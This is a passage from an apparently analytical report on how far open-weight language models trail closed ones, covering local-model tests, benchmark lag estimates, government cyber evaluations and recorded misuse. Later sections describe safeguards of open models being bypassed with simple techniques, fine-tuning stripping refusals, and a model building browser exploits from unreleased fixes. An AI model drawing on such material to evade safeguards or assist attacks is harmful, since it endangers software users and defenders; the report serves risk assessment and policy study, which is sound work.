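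Claude had reported that output at 2 bits was indistinguishable from that at 4 bits, but Willison thought the evaluations looked "quite thin". Woods soon found that the 2-bit version broke tool calling, in which the model asks another program to do something, such as run a search. A tool call has to follow an exact format, so an error that would be minor in prose can make it fail. Woods went back to 4 bits, which fixed the problem but raised the size to 209 GB and lowered the speed to 4.36 tokens per second.

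Others soon pushed the method further. Daniel Isaac ran Kimi K2.5, which has a trillion weights, on a 128 GB MacBook at about 1.7 tokens per second, and another developer got the 397-billion-weight Qwen running on an iPhone at 0.6. These speeds are tolerable for a short answer, but reasoning models often write far more. Qwen 3.8 27B used about 25,500 tokens to draw a pelican for Willison in August. Generating that many at 1.7 tokens per second would take more than four hours.

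### The small models of 2026

The models that fit on a laptop improved a good deal in 2026. On 22 April Willison tried Qwen3.6-27B, which Alibaba claimed was better at coding than its previous open flagship, the 397-billion-weight model. The full-precision files were 55.6 GB, compared with 807 GB for the older model. He ran a 16.8 GB quantized copy, which drew an "outstanding" pelican in just under three minutes at 25.57 tokens per second.

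Its successor, Qwen 3.8 27B, came out on 14 August. Two days later, in *Qwen 3.8 27B is excellent, but it defaults to wildly overthinking things*, Willison (2026) described the best pelican drawing he had yet got from a local model. It took 21 minutes because the model, on its default setting, generated 22,276 tokens of reasoning before the 3,223 tokens for the drawing. With reasoning off, the model took 137 seconds and got the bicycle frame wrong. When he asked for a plain circle on the default setting, it generated reasoning for several minutes and produced an elaborate animation.

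The extra reasoning sometimes helped. He asked the model to build a web page that draws labelled boxes over a photograph. With reasoning on, it produced a working tool from a single prompt and added a demonstration scene with pelicans that he had not requested. With reasoning off, the page drew the boxes in the wrong places.

Speed was his main complaint. He got 15 to 30 tokens per second, while two of OpenAI's hosted models ran at 74 and 184. Qwen 3.8 27B is a dense model, so the computer has to read all 17 GB of weights from memory for every token. The DGX Spark can read 273 GB per second, so it can produce at most about 16 tokens per second if it generates them one at a time. Ornith-1.0 35B, a mixture-of-experts model in a 20 GB file, avoids much of this reading and gave him 103 tokens per second. In multi-token prediction, a mechanism that uses less compute predicts several tokens ahead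 and the main model checks them together. This made Qwen about 72 per cent faster on the Spark.

A programmer with a 64 GB Mac Studio described a similar experience on the blog Pedal Assist Coding. The programmer found that Qwen 3.8 gave good results but took 15 to 20 times as long as Claude Sonnet on some tasks, mainly because it reasoned at great length.

In November, Qwen 3.8 27B was still Willison's favorite model to run on his laptop. In *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, Willison (2026) gave it a task that researchers had set for frontier models. The researchers had trained small neural networks to play simple video games, then asked the models to identify each network's game from its raw weights alone. Qwen correctly identified Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout, taking between 46 and 65 minutes for each, and was still working on a fourth game when he published.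 Kimi K3.1 Pro, running as a hosted model, had needed under ten minutes for Breakout. Willison thought Qwen felt close to the leading closed models of 2025.

Although local models had become good enough for Willison to use, he still relied on hosted models for most of his work. In *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months*, Willison (2026) attributed every major change in what he could do over the preceding year to closed models from companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI. He had used one of them, Claude Fable 5.2, for many software releases in the previous three weeks.

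### Two forecasts from 2023

Willison predicted that LLaMA would remain a proof of concept unless Meta relaxed its licence. This was never properly tested, because Meta relaxed the terms within five months, for Llama 2. Later models replaced the original LLaMA, but the fully open successor he expected took longer. Willison described 2024 as "the year of Llama", when Meta's models were the most popular open-weight ones despite their licence conditions. Models under standard open-source licences moved ahead only in 2025, and even then the Chinese laboratories did not publish their training code or full training data.

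Willison's other forecast was that a small model able to summarise text could also use tools. In March 2023 he explained how this works using the example of squaring the population of Paris. The model writes a Wikipedia search request and stops. A separate program runs the search and adds the result to the conversation. The model then writes a calculator request in the same way and reports the result. He thought that with tools, even a LLaMA-sized model should be able to "way outperform" ChatGPT at solving problems. After the good summary in April, he wrote that he fully expected vicuna-7b to be able to use tools, but he did not test this in that post.

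For a single lookup, he was probably right. In April 2026 he used a Google model, a 2.54 GB download, on his iPhone to call up a map of a San Francisco cinema, although the app froze when he tried to ask a follow-up question. Coding agents are much more demanding because they repeat the loop many times. If each step had a 95 per cent chance of going right and the model could not recover from errors, a chain of 20 steps would succeed only 36 per cent of the time.

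On 30 March 2026, three years after the forecast, Willison quoted Gerganov, the creator of llama.cpp, on why it was hard to find local models that worked well with coding agents. Gerganov mostly blamed the software around the models. Different people write the agent, the template that formats the conversation and the program that runs the model, and he thought it very likely that something in that chain was "still broken in some subtle way". Three days later, Willison ran into what looks like an example. His local copy of Gemma 4 31B responded to every prompt with an endless row of dashes, while Google's hosted copy produced a pretty good drawing of a pelican.

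By June Gerganov was more positive. In a comment that Willison (2026) quoted, he wrote that he had used Qwen3.6-27B as a coding agent almost daily for a month and a half. The tasks were small and mundane, "nothing really impressive", but he found it a helpful tool. Gerganov has an obvious stake in local models, knows the software better than almost anyone, and was using a high-end desktop Mac or a PC with a powerful graphics card. Willison's August trials were also encouraging. Muse Glimmer worked through the Datasette code to answer his question about logins. Qwen 3.8 27B, running on the Spark, gave a "very solid" answer to the same question, then wrote and tested a script to convert the transcript.

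Small models did learn to run tools, but the ones that could do useful work in a coding agent came three years later and had about four times as many weights as vicuna-7b. A model's ability to write good summaries was a poor predictor of how well it could use tools. Willison later attributed much of the improvement to reasoning, which lets a model plan several steps and change the plan after an unexpected result.

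### Pelicans and sums

Willison has never claimed much for the pelican test. At the end of 2024 he called it "a pale imitation" of a proper evaluation. In April 2026 a 20.9 GB Qwen model on his laptop drew a better pelican than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, a hosted frontier model. Willison (2026), in *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes*, said that the test had "firmly exceeded its limits as a useful benchmark" and that laptop models were still "a lot weaker than the frontier". He did not conclude that the Qwen model was better. The test had also depended on laboratories not training for it, and in February a senior Google researcher had promoted a new model with an animation of a pelican on a bicycle. In September Willison (2026), in *2026 in LLMs (so far)*, called it "probably the world's stupidest benchmark", though he was still using it in late November.

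He also ran a much more careful test of Qwen 3.8 27B, repeating an experiment that Colin Frasier had done on OpenAI's GPT-4o more than two years earlier. The model adds two numbers and gives the answer in words. Each number has 1 to 13 digits, which makes 169 combinations of lengths, and the test uses 30 pairs of numbers for each combination, or 5,070 questions in total. Willison had GPT-6 Astra run them on the Spark.

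With reasoning off, Qwen got 1,195 right, or 23.57 per cent. It was nearly perfect when both numbers had one or two digits and almost always wrong when both had more than seven. GPT-4o had done considerably better, scoring 97 per cent on pairs of six-digit numbers, for example, compared with Qwen's 47. A drawing would not have revealed any of this. The result casts some doubt on the impression that Qwen was close to the best closed models of 2025, at least when it answers without reasoning.

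With reasoning on, Qwen got 167 out of 169 sums right. The difference is far too large to be chance, and since Willison used the same model both times, it comes from letting the model work through the sum column by column. Reasoning took so much longer that he tried only one pair of numbers for each combination of lengths, so we can't tell from the two mistakes which sums are hard for it. He expected a second run to give different results.

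## What independent measurements, experiments and incident reports show

Willison runs a prompt or two and judges the result by eye. Several groups have compared open and closed models on large sets of tests, and they usually express the difference as a lag, the time between a closed model first reaching a score and an open-weight model matching it. The lag matters for containment because it is roughly how long a new ability is available only behind a provider's filters. It doesn't measure whether a developer could have built protection into the weights, or whether anyone goes on to do harm.

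### How many months behind

The newest estimate, dated 3 December 2026, comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which used a general index of ability from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. The leading open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score, 368.

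The lag of open models grows by a day every day until someone releases a better one. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. Raschka's figures for earlier models are also for their release days, when the lag was shortest. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 130 and Kimi K3 95. He adds that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, which would make the true lag longer.

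Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026, up from three in an October 2025 analysis. Their research institute, Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The average gap on this index was 8 points, about the distance from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. Scores for single models are less certain. Epoch AI puts Kimi K2.6 at 151.6 (range 148 to 159) and GPT-5.5 at 158.2 (range 155 to 166), so the two ranges overlap.

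Kimi K3 changed some people's minds about the gap. Within days of Moonshot's announcement on 16 July, Nathan Lambert, who used to build open models at the research institute Ai2, estimated in Interconnects' *Kimi K3* that the gap had shrunk from a debated six to nine months to "say 3-5 months". K3 ranked third on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, behind Claude Fable and GPT-5.6 Sol Max. Lambert was judging from early results, before Moonshot had published the weights, but Raschka's 95 days falls at the low end of his range. By 1 September the top four models on that index were closed and the next four open, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). Mozilla campaigns for open source, but the ranking was Artificial Analysis's.

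US government testers have found a wider gap. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. It was the most capable Chinese model CAISI had assessed, but about eight months behind the American frontier, according to dig.watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. In 2025, CAISI found that earlier DeepSeek models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost and security, and that November it judged Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at its release.

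### Why the choice of test matters

Much of the disagreement probably comes from the tests. In *How far behind are open models?*, Håvard Tveit Ihle, who runs the WeirdML benchmark, and others used results from 17 benchmarks. On most of them, they set a threshold at every 5 per cent and measured the time between a closed model first crossing it and an open model doing so. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview came out on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 crossed several of the same thresholds on 20 January 2025. That gap is 4.3 months, the same as Raschka's 130 days.

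The current lag of open models behind closed ones was four to six months on nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months on eight private ones, whose questions are unpublished. The obvious explanation is that some developers of open models train on public test questions, by accident or on purpose, or keep adjusting a model until it does well on them. Ihle and his co-authors suspect that the gap is even wider on real work, though they call this speculation.

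The private figures may also be too high. People who run private tests often use outside companies to host the open models so that the developer never sees the questions, but those companies sometimes serve a slightly faulty copy. OpenAI also has access to most of the problems in FrontierMath, one of the private tests, which could inflate closed models' scores. The analysis appears to predate Kimi K3, so its finding that the gap had been growing since R1 may be out of date.

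A model can lag only slightly on benchmarks and still not be useful. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues claim in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, while Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow. "Nobody" is surely an exaggeration, but if they are roughly right, open models came closer to the frontier in practical usefulness in 2026, even though K3's benchmark lag was only about a month shorter than R1's.

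### What it takes to run them

These lags are for the best open-weight models, which few people can run at home. Kimi K3, for example, uses only 16 of its 896 experts at a time, but all of them have to be in memory for it to run at normal speed. Even with the 4-bit weights that NVIDIA notes Moonshot trained it to use, the files come to 1.56 TB.

An Nvidia H100, a common data-centre chip, has 80 GB of memory:

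1,560 GB ÷ 80 GB = 19.5 chips

Twenty chips would hold the weights but leave almost no working space. H100s usually come eight to a server, so a realistic minimum is three servers, and a service with many users would need more. Karpathy's nanochat project assumed a price of $24 an hour for one such server in 2025, so three would cost $72 an hour. Most hobbyists couldn't afford that, but a company or an organised criminal group easily could. Someone who rents the chips depends on a provider again, although a cloud company doesn't normally read its customers' prompts.

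The best estimate for hardware that people own dates from August 2025, when Epoch AI found that a single top gaming card, Nvidia's RTX 5090 at under $2,500, could run models that matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months before. Epoch warned that the real lag might be somewhat longer, because small models are more likely to be optimised for particular benchmarks. Epoch's *Open-weight models*, a list of its findings that runs to the end of October 2026, has no later estimate for consumer hardware. Willison's remark in November 2026 that Qwen 3.8 27B felt close to the leading closed models of 2025 implies a lag of 11 to 23 months, mostly longer than Epoch's 6 to 12.

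### Hacking ability

General rankings are a poor guide to dangerous abilities such as hacking, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured separately. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, reports results on 70 short tasks and on simulated networks that a model must attack from start to finish. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months before it. On the main simulated network, a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model nearly seven months older. Through most of 2025, the lag had been six to ten months. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has fewer of them.

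Kimi K3 did less well at hacking than its overall rank suggests. UK AISI and CAISI tested it on 41 flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 scored 32 per cent, against 24 for GLM-5.2. K3 never reached the most serious outcome, running arbitrary code on the target, which the best American models reached on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. In a 32-step attack on a test network, K3 got to step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models, and completed the attack once in ten attempts. The network had no defenders, and nothing happened if the model set off an alarm, so a real company should be harder to break into.

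The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability. That is the right way to compare abilities, but a criminal has to use the public versions, which have the safeguards on. The gap is therefore smaller for a criminal, who may find an open model that is months behind more useful than a stronger hosted model whose safeguards block the request.

On 14 August, Z.ai said GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that by October GLM-5.3 was the top open-weight model on Epoch's hacking index, matching the best closed models of six to seven months earlier.

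Anthropic thought GLM-5.3 was closer than that. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) compared it to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April, less than five months before the GLM-5.3 weights came out. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in showing that open release is dangerous. But both findings may be right, since a model can be strong at building exploits and weaker at the other skills in a combined index.

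| Estimate | Date | Open models compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general index | 3 months |
| Interconnects | July 2026 | Kimi K3, overall judgement | 3–5 months |
| Edwards and Emberson | May 2026 | Best models since January, general index | 4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 2026 | Best models, public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 2026 | Best models, private benchmarks | 8–10 months |
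| CAISI | April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, general measure | 8 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacking | 4–7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI | August 2025 | Models that fit on one gaming card | 6–12 months |

All of these lags are short compared with the time it takes to pass a law or replace old software. Lambert made the same point about a lag of three, six or nine months. AISI also sees the lag as time to prepare, at least for defenders with access to the best closed models.

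### Whether protection can travel with the weights

Trained refusals remain in a model when its weights are released, but fine-tuning can remove them. A more promising idea is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start.

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, filtering text relevant to biological threats out of the training data for some of them. They then tried to put that knowledge back, as an attacker might, by training the models on up to 300 million tokens of such text. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times better than models with existing safeguards added after the main training, and the team saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

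This is the best evidence that some of a developer's safeguards can survive a model's release. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information that someone supplied, for example through a search tool, and Willison's laptop models can already use tools. The filtered models were also about 400 times smaller than Kimi K3, and a larger model may be better at working out what its training data left out. Filtering seems much less suited to preventing hacking, because a model needs many of the same skills to fix a security flaw as to exploit one, and developers want models that can fix them.

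Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it tested how dangerous the larger one could become if someone trained it for harmful purposes. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company made the model as capable as it could in biology and hacking. The trained model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" level of risk in both areas, though it might slightly increase the biological ability available from open models. OpenAI treated the results as one reason to release the models.

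The study shows what a careful developer can do before an irreversible step. But its result was reassuring because gpt-oss was too weak to be very dangerous, and that won't stay true as open models improve. On Epoch's general index, gpt-oss-120b scores 140.8, o3 scores 147.3, and Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from January 2026, scores 148.2. The index doesn't measure biology, but by then it was no longer safe to assume that open models were weaker than o3. Comparing each new model with the open models already available can also miss risk that builds up over many releases, each adding only a little.

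The safeguards that developers shipped mostly performed poorly in the government evaluations of 2026. K3's safeguards never stopped it from attempting an attack in the joint British and American tests. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 also helped to develop exploits and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models. GLM-5.2 seemed harder to trick than other Chinese open-weight models, but CAISI warned that users who host a model themselves can still bypass its safeguards.

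Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 by two weeks, but Fasano and colleagues still bypassed its safeguards with simple techniques in 64 to 100 per cent of their simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Anthropic's safeguarded models, though the comparison favours Anthropic because a hosted model can also have filters outside its weights.

Epoch AI then tested how GLM-5.3 could help an attacker. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the model built working exploits for six versions of the Firefox browser, at about $1,000 each, by working backwards from security fixes that had not yet reached users. The July letter in defence of open weights argued that openness helps get flaws fixed, but in this experiment the published fixes helped the model exploit flaws before users were protected. This was a controlled test, so it doesn't show that criminals have done the same.

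### Misuse on record

Willison's 2023 list of harms included disinformation, and the best-documented recent cases involve a hosted model, ChatGPT. In October 2026 OpenAI banned accounts behind Russian and Iranian influence campaigns, The Record reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. The Russian operators used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents and ran a front research centre in Latin America, apparently staffed by locals who didn't know whom they worked for. Some of their claims spread far enough to draw official denials. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and got nearly 100 articles published or republished in about a dozen outlets, but their AI-written comments on social media seem to have drawn little attention.

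The campaigns support Willison's worry about fake news, but not the part about local models, because the operators used a hosted model with filters and logs. Much of the work was conventional, including finding staff, setting up a plausible institution and placing articles. OpenAI could ban the accounts, but only after the articles were published.

Open models now appear most clearly in cyberattacks, which were not on Willison's list. On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), the attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. The centre said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not new in kind, and that good security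 practice would prevent nearly all those it had seen.

Open models appeal to attackers partly because they are cheaper. On short hacking tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $12.50 per task for Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated $0.28 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, about 45 times less. An attacker who tries thousands of targets may care more about price than about having the best model. The rise also began soon after Z.ai released GLM-5.3, but the centre mentioned resold access too, so open models can't account for all of it.

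Nobody can tell from incident reports whether open or hosted models cause more harm, because misuse of hosted models is easier to trace. OpenAI can read what its users type and connect accounts that behave alike. When someone runs a model locally, investigators usually see only the result, such as a fake article or a break-in, and can rarely tell which model was used. When access to a hosted model is resold, the provider sees the requests but may not know who is behind them.

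A hypothetical example shows how uneven detection can distort the public record. Suppose there are 100 cases of misuse on hosted models and providers notice half, while there are 1,000 on local models and investigators trace 1 per cent. The public record would then contain 50 hosted cases and 10 local ones, although local misuse was ten times as common. The real rates are unknown, so hosted misuse could equally be more common.

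The same problem affects arguments that open models have done little harm. On 6 October Lambert wrote that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3, more than a month after the weights came out, according to Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*. Lambert took this as a reason not to ban open models. The lack of attributed attacks is decent evidence against an immediate catastrophe, which would have been hard to miss, but much weaker evidence against ordinary criminal use, because victims seldom learn which tools the attacker used.

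### Where the evidence agrees and clashes

The measurements, experiments and incident reports are most consistent with each other on routine hacking. Open models are months behind closed ones, their safeguards usually fail, and attackers are using them for cheap, familiar attacks. This supports Willison's claim that providers no longer decide who can use a model's hacking abilities.

The evidence conflicts on how bad the results are. GLM-5.3 built browser exploits for the price of a used laptop, yet ordinary good security practice would have stopped most of the attacks the British agency described. Criminals may need time to learn what the models can do, or they may not need clever attacks while so many systems are badly defended. Cleverer attacks may also have succeeded without anyone recognising them.

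Biology is different because there is no comparable record of people misusing the abilities that cause concern, and waiting for one to settle the question would be dangerous. *Deep Ignorance* suggests that developers can keep some of the dangerous knowledge out of a model before releasing it, but this cannot help with capable models that many people have already downloaded.
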